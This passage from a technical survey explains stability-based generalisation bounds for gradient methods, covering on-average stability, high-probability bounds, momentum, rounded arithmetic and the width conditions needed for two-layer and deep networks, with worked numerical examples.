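$$\ell(w_T; z) = \ell(w_0; z) - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n K_T(z, z_i), \qquad K_T(z, z') = \int_0^T \nabla\ell(w_t; z)^\top \nabla\ell(w_t; z')\,dt.$$

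The function $K_T$ is a kernel like the NTK, except that it follows the gradients along the whole training run instead of freezing them at the start. Stability implies that replacing an example changes this kernel only slightly, so different samples from the same distribution usually lead to similar kernels. The losses that gradient flow can reach from typical samples therefore form a much smaller class than the losses of all networks. For a loss between 0 and 1, the gap is then, with high probability, at most a confidence term, a remainder and the main term

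$$\Gamma = \frac{2}{n}\sqrt{L_S(w_0) - L_S(w_T)}\;\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n\int_0^T \|\nabla\ell(w_t; z_i)\|^2\,dt\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Since the loss falls by at most 1 and no gradient is longer than $L$, $\Gamma$ is at most $2L\sqrt{T/n}$. At training time 10 this bound is 0.063, compared with 4.4 from the stability argument alone. The remainder is the smaller of two terms, one containing the exponential and the other of order $\sqrt{T/n}$. If training fits the data quickly, the gradients shrink and $\Gamma$ stops growing.

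Chen and colleagues computed $\Gamma$ for a two-layer network with 400 hidden neurons, trained by full-batch gradient descent to tell cats from dogs on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images. $\Gamma$ rose at first, then levelled off, and followed the true gap closely. A norm-based bound from 2017 gave 12,557 for the same network. $\Gamma$ also rose with the fraction of labels they randomised. The comparison with the true gap leaves out the bound's remainder term, whose constants are not explicit, and training used the logistic loss, which is not bounded by 1 as the theorem requires. Their version for mini-batches has a remainder of order $T/\sqrt n$, which exceeds 1 at 10,000 examples once $T$ passes about 100.

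Another way to handle non-convex losses is to compare the gradients of the training and test losses instead of the losses. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, do this when the gradients of single examples have only a finite $p$-th moment around their mean, with $p$ between 1 and 2. The expected difference between the two gradients is at most of order $\epsilon + n^{-(p-1)/p}$, where $\epsilon$ measures how much replacing one example changes the gradients. The same exponent appeared for heavy-tailed losses. A small test gradient only means that the weights are near a stationary point of the test loss, where the loss may still be high.

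### Bounds that improve with the training loss

Uniform stability is a worst case over all possible training samples, so it is the same for true and random labels. For the two-layer network in the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues, it therefore cannot give a bound below about 0.89 on the gap between training and test error, even when the network is trained on the true labels.

Lei and Ying (2020), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, replaced the worst case by an average. A procedure has on-average model stability $\epsilon$ if

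$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \|A(S) - A(S^{(i)})\|^2\Big] \le \epsilon^2.$$

The expectation is now also over the samples, which come from the actual distribution with its actual labels. The definition measures the change in the weights instead of the change in the loss.

Their lemma linking this quantity to the gap requires the loss to be non-negative and $\beta$-smooth in the weights. It does not require a Lipschitz constant, a ceiling or convexity. The proof starts from the exchange identity. By smoothness, moving from $A(S)$ to $A(S^{(i)})$ raises the loss on $z_i$ by at most the length of the gradient at $A(S)$ times the distance moved, plus $\beta/2$ times the squared distance. By the small-slope property of smooth non-negative functions, the gradient has length at most $\sqrt{2\beta\,\ell(A(S); z_i)}$. Averaging over the examples with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

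$$\mathbb{E}\,[L_D - L_S] \le \epsilon\,\sqrt{2\beta\;\mathbb{E}\,L_S} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\epsilon^2.$$

The leading term shrinks to zero with the training loss. With $\beta = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound on the gap is 0.105 when the training loss is 0.5, 0.019 when it is 0.01, and 0.005 when it is zero.

A small training loss also makes stochastic gradient descent more stable. The runs separate only when they draw the replaced example, and the length of that step depends on the gradient there, which is short if the loss is small. For convex losses and a constant step size $\eta \le 2/\beta$, Lei and Ying's theorem gives, after $t$ steps,

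$$\epsilon^2 \le \frac{8e\beta\eta^2}{n}\Big(1 + \frac{t}{n}\Big)\sum_{j=1}^{t}\mathbb{E}\,L_S(w_j).$$

The new bound uses the training losses along the run in place of the Lipschitz constant. With $\beta = 1$, a step size of 0.1 and a training loss of 0.01, both on average over the run and at the end, the new bound on the gap after one pass is 0.012, while the bound of Hardt and colleagues with $L = 1$ is 0.2. With a training loss of 0.001 throughout ten passes, the two bounds are 0.019 and 2. But with a loss of 0.5 throughout one pass, the new bound is 0.58, which is worse than 0.2.

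When some setting of the weights has zero test loss, the training losses along the run add up to a constant that does not grow with $t$. Then $\epsilon^2$ is of order $1/n$, and so are the training loss after about $n$ steps and the bound on the gap. Lei and Ying prove that the test loss of the averaged weights is then at most of order $1/n$, the first such rate for stochastic gradient descent from a stability argument. If the best possible loss is positive, the rate is $1/\sqrt n$, with step sizes of order $1/\sqrt n$.

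The method also extends to convex losses with corners, such as the hinge loss $\max(0, 1-z)$, where $z$ is the margin. Near a corner, a tiny difference between the two runs' weights can put them on different slopes, so a step can push the runs apart even when both use the same example. Lei and Ying show that very small steps still give the rate $1/\sqrt n$, but training then takes about $n^2$ steps, or 100 million for 10,000 examples.

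The lemma does not require convexity, but the stability theorem for stochastic gradient descent does. Without convexity, the squared distance between the runs can again grow by a factor of about $(1+\eta\beta)^2$ at each step. Applying the lemma to trained two-layer networks therefore requires a separate argument that their loss is close to convex along the run. *Stability and Generalization Analysis of Gradient Methods for Shallow Neural Networks* (2022) gives such an argument, which is covered in the next section.

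### Bounds that hold with high probability

All the stability bounds above except the one from Chen, Wang and colleagues limit an average over training sets. For a guarantee about one training set, we can apply McDiarmid's inequality to the gap. If a procedure without random choices has stability $\epsilon$ and the loss lies between 0 and $b$, replacing one example changes the test loss by at most $\epsilon$ and the training loss by at most $\epsilon + b/n$. The gap therefore changes by at most $2\epsilon + b/n$, and with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

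$$L_D - L_S \le \epsilon + (2n\epsilon + b)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Bousquet and Elisseeff proved a bound of this form, which is useful only if $\epsilon$ is much smaller than $1/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 examples, $b = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is about 2.5. With a million examples and $\epsilon = 0.001$, it is still about 2.5, because $n\epsilon$ grows tenfold and cancels the tenfold decrease in $1/\sqrt n$.

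McDiarmid's inequality is wasteful here because it treats the changes from different examples as if they could all push the gap in the same direction. Feldman and Vondrák (2019) and Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2020) showed that they mostly cancel. The later result is of order

$$\epsilon\,\ln n\,\ln(1/\delta) + b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Without the hidden constants, this is 0.29 at 10,000 examples and $\epsilon = 0.01$, and 0.043 at a million examples and $\epsilon = 0.001$.

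This bound requires the ceiling $b$, which the exchange proof did not need. Zhu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n^2)*, point out that the last term remains no matter how stable the procedure is. For example, a network fixed in advance is perfectly stable, but its training loss still varies from sample to sample. The rare-input example also shows that no small bound could hold with 95% probability without a ceiling or a condition on the moments of the loss.

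The term does not limit how close a procedure comes to the best possible test loss. Much of the sampling noise affects the trained weights and the best weights alike, so it cancels when we compare their test losses. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021) proved that, with high probability, the gap between these losses falls like $\ln n/n$ for exact minimisers of the training loss and for projected gradient descent. Zhu and colleagues reach $1/n^2$ under further conditions, and their bound does not depend on the number of weights. An earlier result with the same rate required more examples than weights. But these results assume that the loss is strongly convex or has a similar property, which two-layer networks generally do not satisfy across all their weights.

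### Momentum

Practitioners often add momentum to stochastic gradient descent. Each step then follows a running sum of past gradients, in which a gradient's weight is multiplied by $\rho$, often 0.9, at every later step. Hardt and colleagues conjectured that momentum speeds up training but may harm generalisation. The stability argument predicts some harm, because the replaced example's gradient stays in the running sum and affects later steps.

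For convex losses, this harm can be severe. Attia and Koren constructed a smooth convex problem on which the uniform stability of full-batch gradient descent with Nesterov momentum worsens exponentially with the number of steps. An earlier positive result for stochastic gradient descent with momentum required a strongly convex loss and, with typical penalty strengths and step sizes, a $\rho$ of order $1/\sqrt{nT}$, which is about 0.0001 for 10,000 examples and 10,000 steps.

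Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, cover every $\rho$ from 0 up to but not including 1, for convex smooth losses without a Lipschitz constant. For the standard form of momentum, they obtain

$$\epsilon^2 \le \left(\frac{2(1+\rho)^2}{(1-\rho)^3} + \frac{t}{(1-\rho)^2 n}\right)\frac{8e\beta\eta^2}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\mathbb{E}\,L_S(w_k).$$

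At equal step sizes, momentum increases $\epsilon$ by a factor of order $(1-\rho)^{-3/2}$, which is about 32 for $\rho = 0.9$. But momentum also makes each gradient move the weights $1/(1-\rho)$ times as far in total, so a fairer comparison at $\rho = 0.9$ uses a step size ten times smaller with momentum. At equal training losses, the factor is then about 5 after one pass and 1.3 after a hundred passes. This fits their result that, after at least about $n/(1-\rho)$ steps with suitable step sizes, the test loss approaches the best possible at the same rate as without momentum. The theorem allows only small step sizes, at most 0.0025 for $\rho = 0.9$ and $\beta = 1$.

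The exponential example is consistent with this because it concerns the worst pair of samples and full-batch steps with momentum that grows towards 1, whereas Lei, Wang and Yuan average over samples and use random single examples. They show that on-average stability worsens at most polynomially, even when momentum varies over time.

### Rounded arithmetic

The proofs above assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (Shin and Park, 2026) studies training in which weights must be multiples of a fixed spacing $\Delta$ and every update is rounded to the nearest multiple. With this rounding, the stability argument fails for full-batch gradient descent even on convex smooth losses.

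Their construction uses a single weight $w$ that starts at zero, examples $z$ equal to 0 or 1, and the loss $-zw$. The gradient step is $\eta$ times the fraction of ones in the sample. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1, and the rounding unit $\Delta$ is also 0.1. A sample with 5,000 ones gives a step of 0.05, a tie that rounds to zero, so the weight never moves. With 5,001 ones, the step is 0.05001, which rounds to 0.1, so after 100 steps the weight is 10. Replacing one example therefore changes the loss on $z = 1$ by 10, compared with 0.001 in exact arithmetic. The rounding threshold is equally sharp at every sample size $n$, so the uniform stability is of order $T$ however large $n$ is.

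The true gap is far smaller. If zeros and ones are equally likely, the expected gap after 100 steps is about 0.02, because few samples fall close enough to the threshold for one example to matter. This is still about 80 times the gap in exact arithmetic. Shin and Park prove that, for examples with two possible values, the gap is at most of order $T/\sqrt n$, compared with $T/n$ without rounding, and that the larger rate is unavoidable. Uniform stability gives a vacuous bound here, although the procedure generalises, because it depends on the worst case, which only a few samples produce.

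Stochastic gradient descent is less sensitive to replacing one example. When two runs draw the same example, each computes its step from that example alone, so the replaced example cannot move the step across a rounding threshold. With one weight, the stability is at most $(2\eta L + \Delta)LT/n$, which is 0.3 after one pass with $L = 1$ and $\eta = \Delta = 0.1$. With two or more weights, rounding each coordinate separately can increase the distance between the runs even when they draw the same example, and the stability can grow like $T^2/n$ during the first pass.

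Randomised rounding removes the sharp threshold by rounding up or down with probabilities that make the result correct on average. For full-batch gradient descent, the difference between the runs then shrinks again as the sample grows. But the random errors add up over the coordinates, so the difference can grow like the fourth root of the number of weights, which does not happen in exact arithmetic.

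How much this matters in practice depends on the spacing. The full-batch construction needs steps longer than half the spacing, and its effect is about $\Delta L T$. Ordinary 32-bit numbers near 1 are about $10^{-7}$ apart, so if the result carried over to them, 100,000 steps would add at most about 0.01. Shin and Park expect their analysis to extend to such numbers only while the weights stay within a range of constant spacing. Training methods for low-precision networks often update a high-precision copy of the weights instead, which Shin and Park's model does not cover.

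## Stability of gradient descent on two-layer networks

The convex stability proof fails for a two-layer network with a trained hidden layer, because a gradient step can push two runs apart even on data they share. How fast the runs separate depends on the most negative curvature of the training loss. In a wide network this curvature is close to zero, and several papers since 2021 have used this to prove stability bounds for gradient descent with constant step sizes.

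### Why width makes the loss nearly convex

Take the network with the factor $1/\sqrt m$, output weights $a_r$ fixed at plus or minus one, and inputs of length at most 1. Suppose the activation has slope at most 1 and a second derivative of size at most $B$. For tanh, an S-shaped function with values between $-1$ and 1, $B$ is about 0.77. If $\phi(z)$ is the logistic loss at margin $z = y f(x)$, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the hidden weights is

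$$\phi''(z)\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top + y\,\phi'(z)\,\nabla^2 f.$$

The first term has no negative eigenvalues because $\phi'' \ge 0$, so any negative curvature comes from $\nabla^2 f$. The output is a sum over neurons, so second derivatives that involve two different neurons are zero. $\nabla^2 f$ is therefore block diagonal, with one block $\frac{a_r}{\sqrt m}\sigma''(w_r^\top x)\,xx^\top$ per neuron. Each block has operator norm at most $B/\sqrt m$, and so does $\nabla^2 f$, because the norm of a block-diagonal matrix is the largest norm among its blocks. Since $|\phi'| \le 1$, the Hessian of the training loss has no eigenvalue below $-B/\sqrt m$. A function with such a lower bound on its Hessian eigenvalues is called weakly convex.

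Now run gradient descent on two samples that differ in one example. If the step size $\eta$ is small enough, a step on the shared examples multiplies the distance between the runs by at most $1 + \eta B/\sqrt m$. The differing example adds at most $2\eta/n$. After $T$ steps the distance is at most

$$\frac{2\eta T}{n}\,e^{\eta T B/\sqrt m},$$

which also bounds the expected gap, because the loss changes by at most the change in the weights. For a tanh network with 10,000 neurons, 10,000 examples and a training time $\eta T$ of 100, the exponential is about 2.2 and the bound is 0.043. The general non-convex bound in the previous section was about $10^{39}$ at the same training time and sample size. With only 100 neurons the exponential is about 2,200 and the bound is vacuous.

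Richards and Rabbat (2021) gave an argument of this kind that requires a width of order $(\eta T)^2$. The bound on the gap between test and training loss grows with training time, while the training loss falls at best like $1/(\eta T)$. The resulting bound on the test loss is smallest when $\eta T \approx \sqrt n$, where it is of order $1/\sqrt n$.

### Squared loss and the nearest network that fits the data

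The slope of the squared loss is unbounded, so the lower bound on the curvature can decrease as the weights move. Richards and Kuzborskij (2021), in *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks*, handle this case when the inputs and labels are bounded and the activation, such as tanh or the sigmoid, is bounded and has bounded first and second derivatives.

For a network of width $m$, the most negative curvature of the training loss between two weight settings, one of which has a bounded loss, is at most of order $1/\sqrt m$ in magnitude, times the larger of 1 and the distance between them. Gradient descent cannot move far in a given time, because each step lowers the training loss by at least $\frac{\eta}{2}$ times the squared length of the gradient and the loss cannot fall below zero. The weights after $t$ steps are therefore within $\sqrt{2\eta t\,L_S(W_0)}$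 of the start. Two runs that start from the same weights, on training sets that differ in one example, are then at most of order $\sqrt{\eta t}$ apart, and the curvature between them is no lower than about $-\sqrt{\eta t/m}$. Over $t$ steps, this curvature increases the distance between them by only a constant factor if $m$ is at least of order $(\eta t)^3$.

The training loss needs a wider network. Without convexity, the usual comparison with a reference network leaves an error of order $(\eta T)^{3/2}/\sqrt m$. Reducing it to $1/(\eta T)$ takes a width of order $(\eta T)^5$. Under that condition,

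$$\mathbb{E}\,L_D(W_T) \le \Big(1 + C\,\frac{\eta T}{n}\Big(1 + \frac{\eta T}{n}\Big)\Big)\;\mathbb{E}\min_W\Big[L_S(W) + \frac{c\,\|W - W_0\|_F^2}{\eta T}\Big],$$

where $C$ and $c$ do not depend on $n$, $T$ or $\eta$. The minimum runs over all weight settings, so we can insert whichever network gives the smallest value. If some network at distance $D$ from the start fits the data exactly, the expected test loss is of order $D^2/(\eta T)$ for training times up to $n$. With 10,000 examples, a training time of 100 gives $D^2/100$ and calls for about $10^{10}$ neurons, leaving out constants. A training time of 10,000 gives $D^2/10{,}000$ but calls for about $10^{20}$.

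This bound contains the NTK result of Arora and colleagues as a special case. The linear approximation at the starting weights fits the data exactly at a squared distance of about $y^\top H^{-1}y$ from those weights, where $H$ is now the kernel matrix for the smooth activation. Using that network in the bound gives a squared error of order $y^\top H^{-1}y/n$, whose square root is their bound on the absolute error, up to logarithmic factors. The new bound is better if a network closer to the starting weights also fits the data. It also holds for any starting weights, while the NTK analysis requires random ones.

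Richards and Kuzborskij also allow noisy labels. If training stops early, at time $n^\alpha$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the expected test loss approaches the best possible value as the sample size $n$ grows, provided that some network at a fixed distance from the initialization reaches that value. The bound of Arora and colleagues is vacuous in this setting.

An older stability argument assumes gradient dominance, meaning that the loss exceeds its minimum by at most $\|\nabla L_S\|^2/(2\mu)$. Wide networks meet this condition near initialization, and the argument then bounds the gap between test and training loss by a quantity of order $\rho/(\mu n)$, where $\rho$ is the smoothness constant. But for typical random inputs in $d$ dimensions, $\rho/\mu$ grows like $n/d$, so the bound is of order $1/d$ and does not improve with more training examples.

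### From the fifth power to the third

In *Stability and Generalization Analysis of Gradient Methods for Shallow Neural Networks* (2022), Lei, Jin and Ying keep the same assumptions and reduce the required width to order $(\eta T)^3$. The earlier proof bounded the distance between the two runs by adding up how far each had moved from the start, ignoring that they share all but one example. Lei, Jin and Ying show that the distance is only of order $(\eta t)^{3/2}/n$. For 10,000 examples and a training time $\eta t$ of 100, this reduces the bound from 10 to 0.1, ignoring constants.

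They also improve the analysis of the training loss. The earlier bound on the distance to the reference network grew like $\sqrt{\eta t}$. The new proof uses the stability bound to replace training losses with test losses, which cannot fall much below the reference network's loss. The expected distance then stays constant in the cases that matter.

The resulting bound on the gap depends on the training losses along the run:

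$$\mathbb{E}\,[L_D(W_t) - L_S(W_t)] \le \Big(\frac{4e\,\eta\rho}{n} + \frac{4e^2\eta^2\rho^2 t}{n^2}\Big)\sum_{j=0}^{t-1}\mathbb{E}\,L_S(W_j).$$

With 10,000 examples and the largest allowed step size, $\eta = 1/(2\rho)$, the gap after 100 steps is at most 5.5% of the average training loss so far. After 10,000 steps, it is at most about 13 times the average so far, so the bound is useful only if the training loss was close to zero for most of the run.

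If a network at a fixed distance $D$ from the start has the best possible test loss $L^*$, gradient descent comes within order

$$\frac{\eta T}{n}L^* + \frac{D^2}{\eta T}$$

of it. With noisy labels, $L^*$ is positive, and $\eta T \approx \sqrt n$ gives a rate of $1/\sqrt n$. Without label noise, $L^*$ can be zero. The first term then disappears, and training for $\eta T \approx n$ gives $1/n$. If the distance to good networks grows without limit as their loss approaches $L^*$, both rates are slower. In one intermediate case they become $n^{-1/3}$ and $n^{-1/2}$.

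The explicit constants are fairly mild for short training. Suppose a tanh network is trained for 100 steps of size 0.28 on 10,000 examples, with inputs and labels of size at most 1, a starting output of zero, and a good network at distance 1. The conditions on the gap then require about 11,000 neurons, and those on the training loss require about 170,000. Once the cubic term dominates, ten times as many steps require about a thousand times as many neurons.

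The same rates and power of 3 hold for stochastic gradient descent. Its proof is harder because the training loss can rise from one step to the next, so Lei, Jin and Ying bound the weights' distance from their initial values by induction and control the curvature of each example's loss separately. To reach a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ on 10,000 examples, full-batch gradient descent computes on the order of a million single-example gradients and stochastic gradient descent 10,000. The guarantee for stochastic gradient descent bounds the average test loss over the run, while the full-batch guarantee bounds the test loss of the final network.

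### The factor in front of the network

Wang, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, replace the factor $1/\sqrt m$ in front of the network with $m^{-c}$, where $c$ is between 1/2 and 1. A larger $c$ gives each neuron less influence on the output, so the negative curvature shrinks faster as the width grows. If the best network has weights of bounded norm, the width that gives a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ falls from order $n^{3/2}$ at $c = 1/2$ to order $n^{3/4}$ at $c = 1$. For 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, the width falls from a million neurons to 1,000. The proof also removes a hard-to-check assumption made by Lei, Jin and Ying, that the expected test loss never falls below that of the reference network during training.

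The comparison makes large values of $c$ look better than they are. Hidden weights of norm $\|W\|_F$ can make the output differ from a constant by at most about $m^{1/2-c}\|W\|_F$. At $c = 1$, this is of order $1/\sqrt m$ if the norm is bounded, so even the best network of bounded norm is almost constant. For the output to vary by a fixed amount, the norm has to grow at least like $m^{c-1/2}$. With norms of that size, the result of Wang and colleagues covers only $c < 3/4$ and requires width of order $n^{3/(6-8c)}$, which is $n^{1.5}$ at $c = 0.5$, $n^{2.5}$ at $c = 0.6$ and $n^{7.5}$ at $c = 0.7$. The usual factor $1/\sqrt m$ therefore gives the mildest condition for targets of fixed size.

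### Curvature that shrinks with the training loss

All these widths grow like a power of the training time. Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*, reduce this to a power of its logarithm for the logistic loss. Since the slope of the logistic loss never exceeds the loss, we can replace the limit of 1 on the slope by the loss in the calculation at the start of this section. Every eigenvalue of the second-derivative matrix is then at least

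$$-\frac{B}{\sqrt m}\,L_S(W).$$

Taheri and Thrampoulidis call this self-bounded weak convexity. As training lowers the loss, the loss surface around the network becomes closer to convex.

To use this, we need to control the training loss between the two runs, not just at their current weights. Suppose two weight settings are at distance $d$, and let $\kappa = B/\sqrt m$. If the training loss on the line between them is highest at an interior point $W^*$, its slope along the line is zero there. Moving from $W^*$ to either end can then lower the loss only through negative curvature, by at most $\frac{\kappa}{2} d^2 L_S(W^*)$. So

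$$L_S(W^*) \le \frac{1}{1 - \kappa d^2/2}\,\max\{L_S(W_1),\,L_S(W_2)\}.$$

If $\sqrt m \ge B d^2$, the loss anywhere on the line is at most twice the larger loss at the ends.

The stability proof compares gradient descent on all $n$ examples with a run that leaves out example $i$. Let $\delta_t$ be the distance between their weights after $t$ steps.

1. The gradient on example $i$ is at most as long as its loss $\ell_i$, so $\delta_{t+1} \le (1+\beta_t)\,\delta_t + \frac{\eta}{n}\ell_i(W_t)$. Here $\beta_t$ is at most $2\eta B/\sqrt m$ times the larger training loss of the two runs.
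2. The training losses along a run, multiplied by $\eta$, add up to a number of order $D^2$, where $D$ is the distance from the start to a reference network with a small loss. If $\sqrt m$ is large compared with $D^2$, all the $\beta_t$ together add up to at most 2/3, and the total stretching is less than a factor of 2.
3. Averaging over $i$ turns the single losses into the training loss. The average distance between the runs is then at most $\frac{2\eta}{n}$ times the sum of the training losses along the run.

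In the simpler argument, every step multiplies the distance by the same factor, so the width has to grow with the number of steps. Here, that factor approaches 1 as the loss falls.

The theorem holds for any reference network $\bar W$ at distance $D$ from the start that satisfies $\eta T L_S(\bar W) \le D^2$ and $\eta L_S(W_0) \le D^2$. If $m \ge 4096\,B^2D^4$ and the step size is at most about 1,

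$$L_S(W_T) \le 2L_S(\bar W) + \frac{5D^2}{2\eta T}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,[L_D - L_S] \le \frac8n\,\mathbb{E}\big[\eta T L_S(\bar W) + 2D^2\big].$$

If a network with loss $1/T$ lies at a distance that grows only logarithmically with $T$, the expected test loss is of order $1/T + 1/n$, up to logarithms. The table compares the widths the three analyses require, omitting constants and powers of the distance. The numbers are for 10,000 examples.

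| Analysis | Loss | Width for rate $1/\sqrt n$, noisy labels | Width for rate $1/n$, no label noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richards and Kuzborskij | squared | $n^{5/2} = 10^{10}$ | $n^5 = 10^{20}$ |
| Lei, Jin and Ying | squared | $n^{3/2} = 10^6$ | $n^3 = 10^{12}$ |
| Taheri and Thrampoulidis | logistic | not covered | $\ln^4 n \approx 7{,}200$ |

### An example with all the constants

Taheri and Thrampoulidis illustrate the theorem with a tanh network that starts from zero weights, on data that a linear classifier separates with margin $\gamma$. Let $v$ be the direction of that classifier. If every neuron has the weight vector $\pm\alpha v$, with the same sign as its output weight and $\alpha = 2\ln(1/\epsilon)/(\gamma\sqrt m)$, then the margins are at least $\ln(1/\epsilon)$, so the training loss is at most $\epsilon$. These weights are at distance $2\ln(1/\epsilon)/\gamma$ from the starting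 point.

Suppose $\gamma = 0.5$ and $T = n = 1{,}000{,}000$, with inputs of length 1. For $\epsilon = 1/T$, the distance $D$ is $4\ln(10^6) \approx 55.3$, and its square is about 3,054. The paper's theorem for networks that can fit the data bounds the gap by $24D^2/n \approx 0.073$. However, that theorem limits the step size by the squared distance at $\epsilon = 1$, which is zero here, so it allows no positive step size. The general theorem above has no such condition, and with a step size just under 1 it bounds the gap by $8(1 + 6{,}108)/10^6 \approx 0.049$ and the training loss by 0.008.

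Both theorems have the same width condition, which requires about $2.3\times10^{10}$ neurons. This is the product of $\ln^4(10^6) \approx 36{,}000$ from the logarithm, $(2/\gamma)^4 = 256$ from the margin, and about 2,400 from the constants. The logarithm matters mainly because it makes the required width grow slowly with training time. Training for $10^{12}$ steps would require only 16 times as many neurons, while a condition of order $(\eta T)^3$ would require $10^{18}$ times as many.

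A less accurate reference network improves both numbers. With $\epsilon = 0.0008$, the squared distance falls to about 814 and the required width falls to 1.6 billion. The gap is then at most 0.019 and the training loss at most 0.004, so the expected test loss is at most 0.023 and the expected error rate is at most about 3.3%.

In this example, the billions of neurons together compute only what a single neuron could. All weights start at zero, so neurons with the same output sign receive the same gradient at every step, and neurons with opposite signs move in opposite directions. Because tanh is odd, the network always computes $\sqrt m\,\tanh(u^\top x)$ for a single vector $u$. At the required width, $u^\top x$ stays so close to zero that tanh is practically linear. The network is in effect a linear classifier, so the convex proof would have been enough.

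### Separation by the starting features

The theorem is more informative for random starting weights and data with an NTK margin $\gamma$. If the starting outputs are at most $C$ in size, the distance to a network with loss $\epsilon$ is at most $(2C + \ln(1/\epsilon))/\gamma$. The gap is then at most

$$\frac{24\,(2C + \ln T)^2}{\gamma^2 n},$$

and the required width is $4096\,B^2(2C+\ln T)^4/\gamma^4$. With $C = 1$ and the other numbers as before, the gap is at most 0.024 and the width is about 2.4 billion. Ji and Telgarsky's width condition for ReLU networks grows like $1/\gamma^8$ instead, so for small margins the new condition is much milder.

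For the distribution of Wei and colleagues in $d$ dimensions, Taheri and Thrampoulidis obtain a test loss of order $d^3/n$ with about $d^6$ neurons. The margin is of order $1/d$, which contributes a factor $d^2$ to the rate. The other factor $d$ comes from $C$, because the starting output has to be small on all $2^d$ or so possible inputs at once, and the bound on it is of order $\sqrt d$. Starting the neurons in pairs that cancel, as Lei and colleagues do in their ReLU analysis, would make the starting output zero and should remove this factor $d$.

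The result also depends on how fast the loss falls for large margins. For a loss that falls like $z^{-k}$, a network needs margins of about $T^{1/k}$ to reach a loss of $1/T$, so its weights have to move much further. The bound on the gap becomes $T^{2/k}/n$, and the required width becomes $T^{4/k}$. For $k = 4$ and $T = n$, the bound is $1/\sqrt n$ and the width is $n$.

### Deeper networks with smooth activations

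Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2024), in *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*, extend the argument to any number $k$ of hidden layers. This is difficult because the second derivative of a deep network's output depends on how far the weights have moved, and is of order $R^{3k}/\sqrt m$ at distance $R$ from initialization. The proof therefore shows by induction that the weights stay close to both the initialization and the reference network throughout training.

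For data with NTK margin $\gamma$, the expected test loss after about $n$ steps is at most of order $e^{O(k)}/(\gamma^2 n)$, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier bounds for deep ReLU networks either grew with the width or fell only like $1/\sqrt n$. The factor $e^{O(k)}$ comes from the length of the output's gradient at the starting weights, which can grow exponentially with the depth $k$. A later bound by Li and colleagues for deep ReLU networks avoids this factor.

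For $k$ hidden layers, the width condition is $m \ge 4\beta_k^2(6D)^{6k+4}$, where $\beta_k$ depends only on the depth. With one hidden layer the exponent is 10, compared with 4 in the two-layer theorem. In the tanh example, where the distance $D$ is 55.3, $(6D)^{10}$ is about $10^{25}$. With two hidden layers the factor becomes $(6D)^{16}$, or about $10^{40}$. With noisy labels, the theorem gives a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ after $\sqrt n$ steps, but it requires a width of order $n^{3k+3}$, which is $10^{24}$ for one hidden layer and 10,000 examples.

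Taheri and colleagues also give a simpler form of the bound,

$$\mathbb{E}\,[L_D - L_S] \le \frac{2.2}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}L_S(W_t),$$

which anyone can compute from a record of the training losses. They computed it for networks with two hidden layers of 250 to 600 neurons on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing, using 2,000 to 12,000 examples. The values were not vacuous and followed the measured gap and test loss well. This is evidence that the sum of training losses is the right quantity, but it is not a certificate. The networks were far narrower than the theorem requires, and each curve came from a single training set, while the bound concerns an average over training sets.

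Wang and colleagues study three-layer networks with the squared loss. Their proof also needs induction, because the argument that the training loss falls at every step no longer applies directly. The rates are again $1/\sqrt n$ in general and $1/n$ without label noise.

### Assumptions that the proofs need

The largest omission is the ReLU. Its slope jumps at zero, so its second derivative has no bound $B$. A smooth approximation does not solve the problem, because $\ln(1+e^{sz})/s$ approaches the ReLU as $s$ grows, but its second derivative reaches $s/4$. At $s = 100$, the width condition of Taheri and Thrampoulidis requires about 1,000 times as many neurons as for tanh, and the required width grows without limit as $s$ increases. The proofs based on Rademacher complexity need no second derivatives, so they also cover the ReLU.

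The two-layer theorems also keep the output weights fixed, but this restriction seems less fundamental. If gradient descent trains the $a_r$ as well, the second derivative of the output gains terms of size at most $1/\sqrt m$ that couple $a_r$ with $w_r$, but still none that couple different neurons. The curvature therefore stays of order $1/\sqrt m$ as long as no single $a_r$ becomes large. The deep-network theorem of Taheri and colleagues already covers trained output weights.

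All the bounds in this section hold in expectation over the training set. If the expected test loss is at most 0.023, Markov's inequality guarantees only that the test loss is below 0.46 on at least 95% of training sets. The high-probability results from the previous section need uniform stability, whereas these proofs average over samples to get better bounds when training losses are small. Zhou and colleagues obtain high-probability bounds for smooth networks by comparing the trained network with gradient descent on the NTK. The squared difference between the two is of order $d\,(\eta T)^4/m$ for a fixed depth.

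Small steps are also a restriction, because they keep the weights near their initial values. Taheri and colleagues study a version of the distribution of Wei and colleagues, where the inputs are $d$ random signs and the label is the product of the first two. They show that a network of constant width with activation $z^2$ learns this task in about $\log d$ steps, using a step size equal to the width and a fresh batch of examples at each step. It needs about $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, while analyses that keep the weights near initialization require $d^2$. Each step roughly doubles the part of the weights that matters for the label, while the noise grows much more slowly.

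The proof uses a linear loss and does not involve stability, since every step uses new data. The logarithmic factors are also large. The theorem requires batches of $d\log^{14}d$ examples, which is about $6\times10^{14}$ for $d = 1{,}000$, while $d^2$ is one million. In experiments with 20 neurons, batches of only $3d$ examples brought the test error below 1%, and the number of steps grew in proportion to $\log d$.

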